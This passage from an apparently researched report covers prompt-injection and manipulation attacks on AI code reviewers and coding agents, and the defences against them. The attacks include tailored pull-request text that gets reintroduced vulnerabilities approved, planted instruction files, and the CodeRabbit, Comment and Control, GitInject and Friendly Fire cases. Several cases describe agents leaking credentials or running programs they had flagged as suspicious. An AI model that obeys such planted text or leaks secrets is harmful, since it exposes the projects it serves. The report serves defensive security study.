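These rejection rates come from a deliberately difficult set of pull requests. Mistakes by Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano helped determine which pull requests were included, which lowers those two models' scores. Every pull request came with a cover story, so the benchmark can't show how many the agents would have approved with a plain description.

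### Reintroduced vulnerabilities, with and without the text

In *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, first released in March 2026, Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues took 33 fixed vulnerabilities from 20 projects that used Claude Code or CodeRabbit as a reviewer. They undid each fix in a private copy of the project and submitted the change for review. When the description only named the changed files, Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 changes and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16. CodeRabbit missed the other three because of a bug in its review pipeline, which the researchers reported to the company. When they emulated a repair, CodeRabbit rejected those three as well.

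Stock phrases barely helped the attacker. The researchers tried every combination of three templates, including appeals to authority and assurances that the code was correct, in 264 tests. Only one test produced a new approval, and CodeRabbit rejected the same pull request in all five reruns. Some templates made the reviewer more suspicious, and Claude Code wrote in one review that "security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments".

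Tailored text worked far better. A language model wrote a description, commit message and comments to suit each change, and revised them when the reviewer objected. The first drafts got the change past Claude Code in 8 of 17 cases and past CodeRabbit in 7 of 16. With up to ten revisions, the totals rose to 17 of 17 and 15 of 16. In one case, the description included a bogus mathematical proof that the vulnerability was impossible, and Claude Code gave the change 10 out of 10 for security. The only change that never got past CodeRabbit used `eval()`, a function that runs text as code. CodeRabbit flagged that call every time, whatever the surrounding text.

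The approvals were fairly stable. When the researchers submitted each successful pull request five more times, Claude Code approved it in 76% of the reruns and CodeRabbit in 66%.

The researchers then removed the text in stages without changing the code. The table shows how many pull requests still got through, including a few with unclear verdicts.

| Text removed | Claude Code (of 17) | CodeRabbit (of 16) |
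|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 15 |
| Description | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message | 1 | 4 |
| Description and code comments | 1 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 3 |
| Plain version, for comparison | 1 | 3 |

After all three were removed, the only pull requests that passed were those that had also passed in the plain version. The text had therefore caused the other approvals, and neither reviewer had lost its ability to find the vulnerabilities.

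Removing only the description helped CodeRabbit much less than it helped Claude Code. CodeRabbit checks some suspected problems by searching the code. In one case, it searched for a function that makes text safe to display on a web page and found its name in a comment, where the attacker had put it. CodeRabbit then dropped its objection, although the program never called the function.

The attacker in this study has a considerable advantage over the defender because projects often publish their review settings. The attacker can test pull requests on a private copy of the reviewer, at an average cost of under $2 per attempt, and submit only the version that passes, so the maintainer never sees the failed drafts. Mitropoulos and colleagues did not test human reviewers, but they expect that people would find the pull requests suspicious. In the Claude Code tests, the attacker used the same model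 as the reviewer, which may have made its arguments unusually persuasive.

### Comments in malicious scripts

Real attackers have tried framing too. The network services company Cloudflare lets customers run small programs, called Workers, on its servers. Its *Threat report* (2026) describes a Worker, found by its analysts in March 2026, that contained thousands of lines in many languages addressed to AI reviewers. Cloudflare calls this prompt injection, but the sample it published only asserts that the code is harmless and doesn't contain a command.

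To measure the effect, the analysts took 100 Workers that the company had already blocked as malicious or abusive. They inserted between 1 and 1,000 similar comments at random points in each script, then asked seven models whether each script was malicious. With 20 comments, the detection rate of one of the cheaper models fell from 90% to 67%, while the three flagship models did as well as before or slightly better. With 1,000 comments, five of the seven models detected more scripts than they had without any, because the repetition itself looked suspicious. Averaged over all seven, detection was 68% with no comments, 67% with 20 and 75% with 1,000.

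Cloudflare nevertheless warns of a "bypass zone" where comments make up less than 1% of a file. Detection there averaged 53.3%, compared with 67.3% for the original scripts. This comparison is probably misleading because the two groups have different mixes of file sizes. Twenty comments are a smaller share of a large file than of a small one, so the group under 1% must contain a disproportionate number of large files. The models did badly on large files even without added comments, detecting 17.6% of the original scripts over 3 MB and about 91% of the rest. Scripts over 3 MB made up a third of the sample. If they made up half of the group under 1%, its detection rate would be about 54% even if the comments had no effect.

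The size result is more relevant to the reading gap because the models never read some of the code they missed. The largest context window in the test held 2.8 MB, so each model received only part of any script over 3 MB. Cloudflare also reports that models overlooked malicious code that did fit in the window when thousands of lines of harmless library code surrounded it.

Very large numbers of comments also caused some flagship models to stop answering in the required format. A system that blocks a script only when it receives a clear "malicious" verdict could then let the script through.

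### Why the studies disagree

In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) concluded that adversarial comments failed to mislead the models he tested. He tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on 100 code samples in Python, JavaScript and Java. Each sample had eight versions of its comments, ranging from none to false claims of a security audit.

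The disagreement comes partly from how much work the attacker puts into the text. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested both extremes on null-pointer dereferences, bugs in which a program tries to use a memory address that may be empty. A coding agent wrote 125 functions containing the bug, and four AI vulnerability detectors reviewed them. A fixed comment saying that the address was never empty reversed 2.6% to 17.3% of the correct verdicts. Comments tailored to each detector's stated reasoning, and revised when they failed, reversed 91.2% to 100%.

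The tailored comments worked by filling a gap in the detector's reasoning. In a related test, a detector correctly concluded that a program might use memory after releasing it, unless a certain function made a copy first. The detector did not have that function's code, and when a comment stated that the function made a copy, it changed its verdict to safe. Someone writing a comment in advance can't anticipate such a specific gap, which is probably why fixed comments and templates did so poorly.

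An attack's success also depends on the reviewing model and the conditions it runs under. The detectors in *ALIBI* ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen models, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the published text attacks against newer reviewers, using 159 known vulnerabilities and allowing up to five reviews of each. Tailored descriptions got 13 vulnerabilities (8.2%) past Claude Sonnet 5, SEVRA-Bench's cover stories got 7 (4.4%) past it, and tailored comments got 2 (1.3%). Each method got 2 past GPT-5.5.

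The five-review limit doesn't explain the drop from 17 out of 17 to 13 out of 159, because every success against Claude Code in the earlier study also came within five reviews. Newer models may be harder to mislead. But Gong and colleagues also let the reviewers run the code and told them to inspect every changed part independently, whereas Mitropoulos and colleagues did not let Claude Code run anything. A project that upgrades its model without giving it the same access and instructions may see less improvement.

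Studies also compare the attack with different baselines. With neutral descriptions, Sonnet 5 approved 10 of the 159 vulnerable changes (6.3%) on first review, so the 13 it approved with tailored descriptions are not much of an increase. However, most of those 13 involved different vulnerabilities from the first 10, so the tailored text may have changed some verdicts, or the reviewer may vary from one run to the next.

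The largest effects may be overstated for a similar reason. In a separate experiment on whole files, Mitropoulos and colleagues added a claim that the code was free of bugs to the prompts of four older models, and detection fell by between 16 and 93 percentage points. An outsider normally can't write in the reviewer's prompt. Most of the models they tested also flagged at least 88% of files in which the vulnerability had already been fixed. A model that flags nearly every file will flag many vulnerable ones by chance, so some of the lost detections were probably lucky guesses.

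The table compares the main results. Its last two columns show the share of harmful code that the reviewer approved or failed to flag.

| Study and reviewer | Misleading text | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitropoulos and colleagues, Claude Code | Tailored text, revised | 1 of 17 | 17 of 17 |
| Mitropoulos and colleagues, CodeRabbit | Tailored text, revised | 3 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Wu and Nita-Rotaru, four detectors | One fixed comment | 0% (detected cases only) | 2.6–17.3% |
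| Wu and Nita-Rotaru, four detectors | Tailored comments, revised | 0% (detected cases only) | 91.2–100% |
| Cloudflare, average of seven models | 20 comments | 32% | 33% |
| Gong and colleagues, Sonnet 5 | Tailored descriptions, revised | 6.3% (one review) | 8.2% (up to five reviews) |

A team using a current flagship model can reasonably expect crude notices to fail. A patient attacker who can test attacks beforehand is a greater concern, especially if the team's reviewer can't run code or uses a cheaper model. Gong and colleagues also show that an attacker can revise the code itself in response to reviews, so checking only the surrounding text does not make a verdict reliable.

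### Who writes the reviewer's rules

The reviewer is supposed to obey instruction files addressed to it, so a command that would be out of place in a code comment is normal in a review-rules file. If a contributor adds a rule exempting date-handling changes from security review, the reviewer has no obvious reason to treat it differently from the team's own rules.

If a reviewer loads its rules from the proposed branch, an outsider can change them without anyone's approval, because anyone who opens a pull request controls that branch. The changed rules then apply to the review of that same pull request. Loading the rules from the base branch prevents this, since only people with permission to merge can change that branch. The reviewer then assesses a proposed rule change like any other edit.

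Copilot reads its custom instructions from the proposed branch. CodeRabbit can also read its settings from that branch, though it has some protection against outside contributors.

Whether a pull request can change the instructions a Claude-based review action follows depends on how the project sets up the job. Mitropoulos and colleagues reproduce the setup used by xbmc, the project behind the Kodi media player. Its review prompt is inside a workflow file, and the job runs on GitHub's `pull_request_target` trigger, which takes that file from the project's existing code, so a contributor can't change the prompt by editing the workflow in a pull request. But the prompt also includes an instruction to check the code against a style guide stored elsewhere in the repository, and the version Claude reads depends on which branch the job downloads. The same is true of CLAUDE.md, unless the job restores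 the team's version before the review. The trigger also gives the job access to the project's secrets, which creates a separate risk that they will be stolen.

A trustworthy rules file can make a reviewer harder to mislead. In one of the template tests, Claude Code cited a project's written policy on database queries when it rejected a reintroduced vulnerability. If the contributor could have edited that policy in the same pull request, Claude Code might have lost its best reason for rejecting the change.

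Loading rules from the base branch delays this attack but does not prevent it. A contributor could submit the new rule by itself, wait for someone to merge it, and send the harmful change later. The team could notice the rule before then if someone reads it.

### Reading a file and judging it

A reviewer has to receive a file to judge it, but the tests on reintroduced vulnerabilities show that receiving it is not enough. If a skipped file is sent to the reviewer, it can still pass review, as the sentence in Ghostcommit's AGENTS.md did.

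Ghostcommit's image contained explicit instructions for agents to copy out secrets, so a bot that opened it would probably have objected. An attacker who expected the reviewer to open the image could make the instructions look like ordinary project procedure and support them with claims the reviewer can't check. None of these studies tested that combination. Their reviewers judged code and did not have to predict how a later agent would respond to a file.

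Judging instructions may be harder than judging code. An exploit can show that code is vulnerable, but whether an instruction is legitimate depends partly on what the project's maintainers want. The remedy that worked in the March study, removing the comments from a source file and assessing the remaining code, is also less useful here, because removing the text from an instruction file or a picture of instructions leaves nothing to assess.

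## Attacks that use the reviewer's own credentials and tools

If a review bot posts a wrong comment or approval, a person may still catch it before the merge, but an attacker who takes control of the bot can use its credentials and tools immediately, whatever the maintainers later decide about the pull request.

### What a review bot can access

Every review bot needs a token, a credential that lets a program act on a code host without a password. The bot uses it to download code and post comments, but many tokens allow more. Amiet reported in *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (2025) that CodeRabbit's GitHub app could also change its customers' code.

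The bot also needs an API key to send text to a language model, and the key's owner pays for whatever anyone sends with it. Some bots let the model run shell commands. Others run conventional analysers on the contributor's files.

When a bot runs inside a project's own automated jobs, the model can easily reach its credentials. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in a GitHub Actions job shares one virtual machine, where any process can read the tokens and keys. If planted text causes a model with a shell to run a command, that command can search settings files, logs and running processes for credentials.

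If the contributor of the date fix persuades the bot to overlook a deleted length check, somebody still has to merge the change, and others can find the flaw in the code. A contributor who instead obtains a token that can write to the repository may be able to change the code without a merge.

The damage also depends on where the bot runs. CodeRabbit reviews code for all its customers on its own servers, so one flaw there can expose every customer. A Claude-based review action runs separately in each project. An attacker who hijacks one normally gets only that project's credentials, but can repeat the attack on other projects with the same setup.

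The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to agents in automated jobs. A review bot on a public project easily meets all three conditions, because it holds secrets, reads strangers' text and posts comments that anyone can see.

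### The configuration file that ran on CodeRabbit's servers

Nils Amiet, a researcher at Kudelski Security, gave a talk in Hamburg in December 2024 about flaws in Qodo's review bot. Afterwards, someone asked whether he had looked at CodeRabbit. By 24 January 2025, he had found a way to run his own code on CodeRabbit's production servers.

CodeRabbit runs dozens of conventional analysers alongside its language model. One of them, RuboCop, checks Ruby code. A project's RuboCop configuration file can name extensions, which are Ruby programs that RuboCop loads and runs. CodeRabbit used whatever RuboCop configuration it found in the repository under review, so the author of a pull request could choose code for CodeRabbit to run.

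CodeRabbit had a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain this kind of code, but ran RuboCop outside it. Amiet signed up for a free trial and opened the pull request in his own private repository, so he didn't need access to any customer's project.

Amiet's code sent him the server's environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. They included API keys for Anthropic and OpenAI, the address and password of a database, and the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub app. GitHub treats any program with that private key as CodeRabbit, so he could create tokens for any account that had installed the app. Each token gave access to the repositories the account had shared with CodeRabbit, including private ones.

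An attacker with the key could have copied private code, rewritten a project's history or replaced the files it offers for download. The app had no permission to edit GitHub workflows, so the attacker couldn't have changed those directly. Amiet notes that they might still have exploited a badly designed workflow by changing other files it used.

The often-repeated figure of a million repositories is probably too high for this key. Amiet took it from CodeRabbit's website and notes that it likely included repositories on GitLab and on customers' own servers, which the GitHub key couldn't access. He also found that accounts had installed the GitHub app more than 80,000 times. Each installation covers at least one repository, so the key gave access to at least tens of thousands of repositories.

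Amiet tested the key on a couple of installations, listed CodeRabbit's own private repositories and went no further. He didn't explore the server in depth because he was worried about disrupting a live service.

### Why the bot's correct warning made no difference

While Amiet's code was running, CodeRabbit's language model reviewed the same pull request and posted a comment correctly warning of a critical security risk. The comment had no effect on RuboCop, which had already received the file as part of the review.

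One component of a review bot can execute a file that another only comments on. CodeRabbit's model read the dangerous configuration file and warned about it, but RuboCop ran the code anyway. The reading gap therefore played no part in this attack, and a better model would have written the same warning. If CodeRabbit had left the file out of the model's review but still passed it to RuboCop, the code would have run without any warning.

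Conventional analysers may execute their own configuration or extensions, even though they don't execute the code they check, and a contributor can supply both. RuboCop was working as intended. Amiet considers it practically impossible to block every such route across dozens of tools, because each update or new tool can open another.

### CodeRabbit's response and the Qodo disclosures

According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company switched RuboCop off within an hour of the report, replaced the exposed credentials within three hours and moved RuboCop into the sandbox within twelve. It then checked its other services and found none running outside the sandbox.

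CodeRabbit and Kudelski Security published their accounts on 19 August 2025, nearly seven months after the report. Neither mentions an earlier notice to customers. CodeRabbit says it found no evidence of malicious activity and that nobody accessed customer data. The claim about customer data may be slightly too strong, because GitHub would probably have returned the names of customers' repositories when Amiet tested the key on other installations. He doesn't report downloading any customer's code.

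Amiet had earlier found a different set of flaws in PR-Agent, the open-source reviewer behind Qodo Merge. *Careful Where You Code* (Amiet, 2024) describes how one of them let outsiders issue GitLab commands through the bot. GitLab runs certain lines in comments as commands if the person or program that posts them has permission. An outsider could ask PR-Agent a question that made it include such a line in its answer, and GitLab would then run the command with the bot's permissions.

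Depending on the bot's permissions, the outsider could approve a proposed change, close it or redirect it to another branch. They couldn't merge it, because GitLab also required the identifier of the latest commit, which PR-Agent never sent. So even a bot that can only post comments can do harm, because a comment's effect depends on what the code host does with the text.

Another flaw was that PR-Agent accepted changes to its settings from comments, including the address to which it sent its credentials. An attacker could replace that address with their own and collect a GitHub or GitLab token, or an OpenAI key, without involving the language model. The sample setup in PR-Agent's documentation gave the GitHub token permission to write to the repository.

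Amiet showed what a stolen token could access by building a simplified copy of a real project's workflow. From that copy, he obtained the credentials for publishing software on Docker Hub, a site that distributes packaged programs. The real project had left out the documentation's list of permissions, perhaps to be more careful. But the repository was created before 2023, so GitHub applied its older defaults, which gave the token more access than the list would have.

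According to the programme of the CCC, the German hackers' association that organised the Hamburg conference, he tried several times to reach PR-Agent's developers to report the flaws, but there was no contact for security reports.

Qodo later acknowledged a flaw that let a researcher run code and reach sensitive credentials. In the undated *Our response to a recent vulnerability disclosure*, Qodo says it has fixed the flaw in both its product and PR-Agent and has found no sign that anyone exploited it. This case is probably separate from the one Amiet published in 2024, since he didn't report running code on Qodo's own systems. Qodo doesn't say which credentials the researcher reached or how long the flaw existed, so its customers can't judge their exposure as well as CodeRabbit's customers could.

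### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan disclosed that text on GitHub could make three AI agents leak their credentials. He worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The attack's name, Comment and Control, is a pun on "command and control", the system an attacker uses to direct hacked computers. Attackers usually need their own server for this, but here GitHub carried both the instructions and the stolen data.

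The table draws on Guan's post, which ThreatCluster republished as *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), and on SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

| Agent | Text that reached it | What leaked, and where | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Anthropic API key and GitHub token, in a review comment and the job's log | Rated it critical, blocked one command, updated its documentation and paid $100 |
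| Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | Gemini API key, in a public comment | Added instructions to the agent's prompt and paid $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden comment in an issue | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens, in a file in a new pull request | First closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it and paid $500 |

Of the tools attacked, only Claude Code Security Review is a review bot. Its harness pasted the pull request's title into the prompt, and the model could run commands in an environment that contained the project's credentials. The model then reported those credentials as a security finding. The attack did not depend on the model skipping any files, because the attacker's text was in the title.

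The other two agents handle issues and coding tasks, but they had the same weakness. Unlike the others, Copilot needed a person to assign it the issue, but that person wouldn't have seen the hidden comment.

Copilot also had three protections that the other two lacked, but each could be bypassed. It removed secrets from the environment of the commands it ran, but those commands could still inspect other processes that held the secrets. A scanner checked new commits for credentials, but the agent encoded the credentials first, as in Ghostcommit. A firewall blocked most outside websites but had to allow GitHub, so the agent could publish the secrets there.

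GitHub normally withholds secrets from jobs triggered by pull requests from forks, so Guan's results don't mean that a stranger can steal secrets from every project that uses these agents. Some projects are exposed because they override this restriction to let their bots review outsiders' work. The restriction doesn't help against the Gemini attack, which used an issue rather than a pull request.

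The vendors' fixes were narrow. Anthropic blocked a command that lists running processes, although Guan points out that other commands can reveal the same information. He didn't attempt a full attack after the fix. Anthropic told him that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That is defensible for a tool that reviews only trusted colleagues' code, but a project might reasonably expect a security reviewer to cope with hostile pull requests. Google's fix relies on the model following the new instructions instead of the attacker's, and the agent kept the same tools.

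GitHub eventually described the Copilot problem as an architectural limitation. According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, GitHub's March 2026 plans for GitHub Actions included a firewall for outgoing traffic and tighter limits on which secrets each job receives.

The Next Web reported in *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* that none of the three companies assigned a CVE number or published an advisory. Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025 and paid him in November. Projects can pin an action to a particular version to avoid unexpected changes, and those still using an old version had no standard warning to update.

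At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers demonstrated similar attacks on the coding agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran in their own GitHub repositories, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026). The researchers ran code on the machines running those agents and stole credentials. The three vendors had shipped similar default settings to their customers.

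### GitInject

GitInject tests such attacks more systematically. Earlier tests of prompt injection often used simulated tools, which only imitate the output of real commands. Isbarov and colleagues instead built a framework that creates a temporary GitHub repository for each test, runs a real workflow in it, checks what the agent did and then deletes the repository.

They tried eleven attacks on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, the maker of a coding agent. The agents ran without a person approving each job. This kind of setup is common. A GitHub search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's action, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's and 1,600 that mention Google's.

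The most effective attacks put instructions in CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md. The attacker added the file in a pull request, and the job downloaded the proposed branch. The harness then loaded the file as the project's own guidance before the review began, even though nobody had merged it. The table compares how many attacks worked when the same kinds of instructions arrived through ordinary text and through one of these files.

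| Model | Pull request description or issue | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

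One of the two file attacks made the agent reveal a credential in its review, and the other made it overlook a vulnerability. Seven of the nine models were susceptible to both. Most models refused the same requests when they appeared in a pull request description. Training them to distrust pull request text had probably helped there, but it didn't protect them from a file that the harness presented as trustworthy.

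A paired test with Google's agent makes the cause clearer. The researchers put the same instruction, meant to obtain the agent's Gemini API key, in either the description or GEMINI.md. With each of the three Gemini models, it failed in all five runs when it was in the description and succeeded in all five when it was in GEMINI.md. The exact wording didn't seem to matter much. Another model rewrote each of two attacks on Sonnet 4.5 in ten ways, and every version worked in CLAUDE.md but none worked in the description.

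To steal the Gemini key, the researchers had to change how the job started so that pull requests from forks could reach the project's secrets. This theft would work against a real project only if it had a similar setting. The attacks on GitHub tokens and on the reviewer's judgement didn't depend on that setting.

The researchers also tried the two Claude attacks on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Both attacks worked in all five runs on each site when the instructions were in CLAUDE.md. When the instructions were in the description instead, the credential theft failed on GitHub and GitLab but worked every time on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's agent may separate a contributor's text from the project's guidance less firmly, but the researchers didn't examine it closely enough to confirm this.

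Attacks on real workflows produced different results from simulations. Of 69 combinations of attack, model and task, 14 succeeded in live tests. AgentDojo, a widely used simulator, missed 10 of the 14, and two other simulators missed all of them. A simulated command can't find a credential that exists only on a real machine. Live testing also exposed at least one false alarm. An attack through error messages worked every time from the repository owner's account, but GitHub never started the job when the pull request came from an outsider's fork.

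Another attack needs no stolen credential. A contributor can fill a pull request description to its maximum length and get the model to write a very long reply, which the project pays for. This worked on every provider's agent that the researchers tested. With Opus 4.7, it would cost the project about $1.11 per pull request, so a hundred of them would be a nuisance at about $111.

The paper's main claim, that every provider was susceptible to at least one serious attack, needs some qualification. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both file attacks, and the results for Cline's agent came from GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model. In one of those tests, an issue led Cline's agent to publish a list of the owner's private repositories. Newer models aren't always safer, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the study, failed both file tests.

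Five runs per attack also leave a lot of uncertainty. Isbarov and colleagues calculate that an attack that failed five times out of five could still succeed in up to 43% of attempts. The refusals by Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 are encouraging, but an attacker could retry by opening more pull requests.

### Friendly Fire

Developers also ask agents to check whole libraries for security problems before using them. For its Friendly Fire demonstration, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, modified a copy of geopy, a Python library for finding places on a map. The researchers added a malicious program disguised as a security checker and a README note recommending that program. When a user asked an agent to test the library's security, the agent ran the program.

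The attack worked on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent was in a mode where a second AI system, instead of the user, approves most commands. That system should have caught the problem, but running a security tool during a security test looks normal.

In some runs, Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files didn't belong to geopy, and Opus 4.8 saw that the program didn't match the source code supplied with it. Both ran the program anyway. With CodeRabbit, the component that spotted the danger had no control over the one that ran the code, whereas here the same agent did both.

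Instructions blunter than those in Friendly Fire may fail. Earlier in 2026, the maintainer of a Java testing tool added text telling coding agents to delete their users' tests, and Claude Code detected it. The Friendly Fire text contained no obvious command to do harm. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained prompt injection, neither found any.

The institute says the attack worked "numerous times" but gives no success rate. It tested one library and didn't try to escape from a sandbox, so it hasn't shown what an attacker could do on a well-isolated machine. A single demonstration also isn't enough to support its broader conclusion that developers of AI models can't fix this weakness. The institute contacted Anthropic and OpenAI, although the attack fell outside both companies' policies for reporting vulnerabilities.

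Something similar could happen to a review bot if a contributor added such a program to a pull request. The bot would need a shell to run the program, which an agent asked to test the branch would have.

### Researchers' demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers carried out all of these attacks, from the one on CodeRabbit to Friendly Fire. CodeRabbit and Qodo report no sign that criminals used the flaws in their products, and Isbarov and colleagues attacked only repositories they had created. The Next Web writes that attackers are already exploiting vulnerabilities of this kind, but it gives no example involving the three agents in Guan's report.

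Cline appears to have suffered a real attack of this kind. On 17 February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of its command-line tool on npm. Isbarov and colleagues, citing Cline's own account of the incident, say that prompt injection in an automated workflow led to stolen credentials.

Criminals are also looking for weaknesses in the automated jobs where many review bots run. Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, describes an AI agent that tried to exploit known kinds of flaws in open-source projects' workflows. The security company StepSecurity identified this attacker on 1 March 2026. Such an agent can test many projects with little effort, so even a rare misconfiguration is worth looking for.

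The July 2026 bug report in Google's Gemini CLI project was also a real attempt to steal a credential through text, but there is no evidence that it succeeded.

A theft could be hard to spot. Guan found that Claude Code Security Review also copied the stolen credentials into the job's log, which few people read. An attacker could collect them there without leaving anything unusual in the pull request's discussion, and the project might not learn of the theft until somebody used the credentials.

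## Defences and what each one covers

A project can narrow the reading gap, G = (P ∩ A) − R, in three ways. The reviewer can read more of the pull request, which enlarges R. The harness can limit what a coding agent opens, which shrinks A. The project can also refuse to merge content that nobody has read. Other defences leave the gap open but limit the damage an agent can do. Attacks that steer a reviewer's verdict or steal its credentials don't depend on the gap, so they need separate defences.

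### Reading images before the merge

The ASSET Research Group built a prototype GitHub app that checks pull requests for attacks like Ghostcommit. According to Cyber Security News, the app searches for invisible characters, which would expose the hidden text in a Rules File Backdoor. It also analyses the code's structure, presumably to catch things like a long, unexplained list of numbers. A language model then reads the instruction files and the images.

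The app uses Gemma 4, a small open model from Google, and runs on one graphics card with 4 GB of memory. Many gaming laptops have more than that, so cost alone is a weak reason for a review bot to skip images.

In a stress test covering fifteen classes of attack, the app caught every malicious pull request and raised no false alarms. The researchers then gave it 80 pull requests it had not seen before, 50 with attacks and 30 without. It caught 49 of the 50 (98%), including every attack that used an image, and flagged none of the 30. Rankiteo mistakenly reports that the app blocked all but one of 80 attacks.

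Thirty legitimate pull requests are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the false-alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing none in 30 is (1 − f)³⁰, which falls to 5% when f is about 9.5%. Zero false alarms in 30 is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 10%. By the same reasoning, 49 detections out of 50 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 91%.

The choice of legitimate examples matters as much as their number. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, Joshua Waldrep of PipeLab argues that a false-positive rate means nothing if the harmless test cases never look like attacks. For this app, a change that updates AGENTS.md and adds a diagram of the team's build process is a much harder case than a spelling correction. The published accounts don't give the number of such hard cases among the 30 legitimate examples.

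The same group designed both Ghostcommit and the app, and the accounts include no attacks written to defeat the app. Images that hide their text would be an obvious next test. The app's model also reads the attacker's text, so misleading text could sway it as it sways other reviewers. An app that reads images still needs separate decoders for PDFs, the charts in notebooks and anything else agents can open.

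Some companies already run similar detectors on real contributions. Datadog uses a system called BewAIre to screen its own employees' changes and the dozens of outside pull requests it receives each week. BewAIre extracts the diff, adds context and passes the result through two language-model stages, which classify the change as benign or malicious and give a reason. Because it starts from the diff, it could miss a Ghostcommit image unless the added context includes the decoded picture.

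### How many alerts would be real

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one pull request in 10,000 is malicious, and a checker catches 98% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million pull requests, 100 are malicious and the checker catches 98 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the other 999,900. Only 98 of the 10,097 alerts are real, or about one in a hundred.

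The table repeats the calculation for other false-alarm rates.

| False-alarm rate | Real alerts per million pull requests | False alerts per million | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98 | 99,990 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 98 | 9,999 | About 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 98 | 1,000 | About 1 in 11 |
| 0.01% | 98 | 100 | About half |

Perfect detection would add only two real alerts to each row, so lowering the false-alarm rate would help far more. A lower rate is hard to demonstrate, because showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 legitimate pull requests without a single false alarm.

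Attacks may be much rarer than one in 10,000. In their census, Nakibly and Babo found about one hidden-text attack per 3.3 million issues, pull requests and comments, although they did not look inside images.

A single project can probably tolerate a 1% false-alarm rate. If it receives 1,000 pull requests a year, that means about ten unnecessary alerts, and a maintainer can open a picture and read it in a minute. At the same rate, the 1.3 billion pull requests merged on GitHub in a year would produce about 13 million false alarms. A vendor choosing a default for every customer therefore has more reason to hesitate than a maintainer protecting one repository.

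A project can raise the share of alerts that are real by running the checker only where an attack is likely. Suppose that one pull request in 100 changes an instruction file or a file that an instruction file refers to, and that all the attacks are among them. Out of a million pull requests, the checker examines 10,000, of which 9,900 are harmless. At the same error rates it raises 99 false alarms and 98 real ones, so about half the alerts are real. The true share would probably be lower, because harmless changes to instruction files resemble attacks more than other harmless changes do. The checker would also miss any attack that relied on an agent finding a file by itself.

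### Reporting unread files and withholding approval

A reviewer that can't read everything can still report what it left out. At present, a clean review may tell the maintainer very little. When the security reviewer from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, finds no problems, it posts the comment "No issues identified." AWS says this confirms that the review finished successfully. The comment doesn't show whether the reviewer opened a new screenshot.

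A useful coverage report would list every changed file and show whether the model received all of it, part of it, only its name, or nothing. It would also identify the commit the bot reviewed, so that an earlier report could not be used to approve a later commit.

The harness should report which files the bot read, because it has a record of what it sent to the model, and the model's own account is easier to corrupt. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes pull requests whose descriptions imitate the record of an earlier tool call, so that the agent treats a malicious commit as one it has already read and found harmless. The researchers confirmed that this could lead Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to merge code they had never reviewed. A log kept outside the model would show that the agent never fetched the commit.

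A coverage report has no effect unless someone acts on it, so projects that let a bot approve changes should also withhold approval when files are unread. CodeRabbit gives its customers some control over this, according to its *Configuration V2 reference*, updated in November 2026. Automatic approval is off by default. If a team turns it on, CodeRabbit approves a pull request once it has reviewed the latest commit, the required discussions are resolved, and the change passes the project's other checks and any risk limits the team has set. A separate setting allows approval when CodeRabbit deliberately skipped the whole review, for example because of a file limit. That setting is also off by default, and teams should leave it off.

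These conditions don't cover a pull request in which CodeRabbit read the source code and skipped one picture. A team can cover that case by listing file patterns for which CodeRabbit must withhold approval:

```yaml
reviews:
  auto_approvals:
    enabled: true
    overrides:
      - enabled: false
        paths:
          - "**/*.png"
          - "**/*.svg"
          - "**/*.pdf"
          - "**/AGENTS.md"
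          - "**/CLAUDE.md"
```

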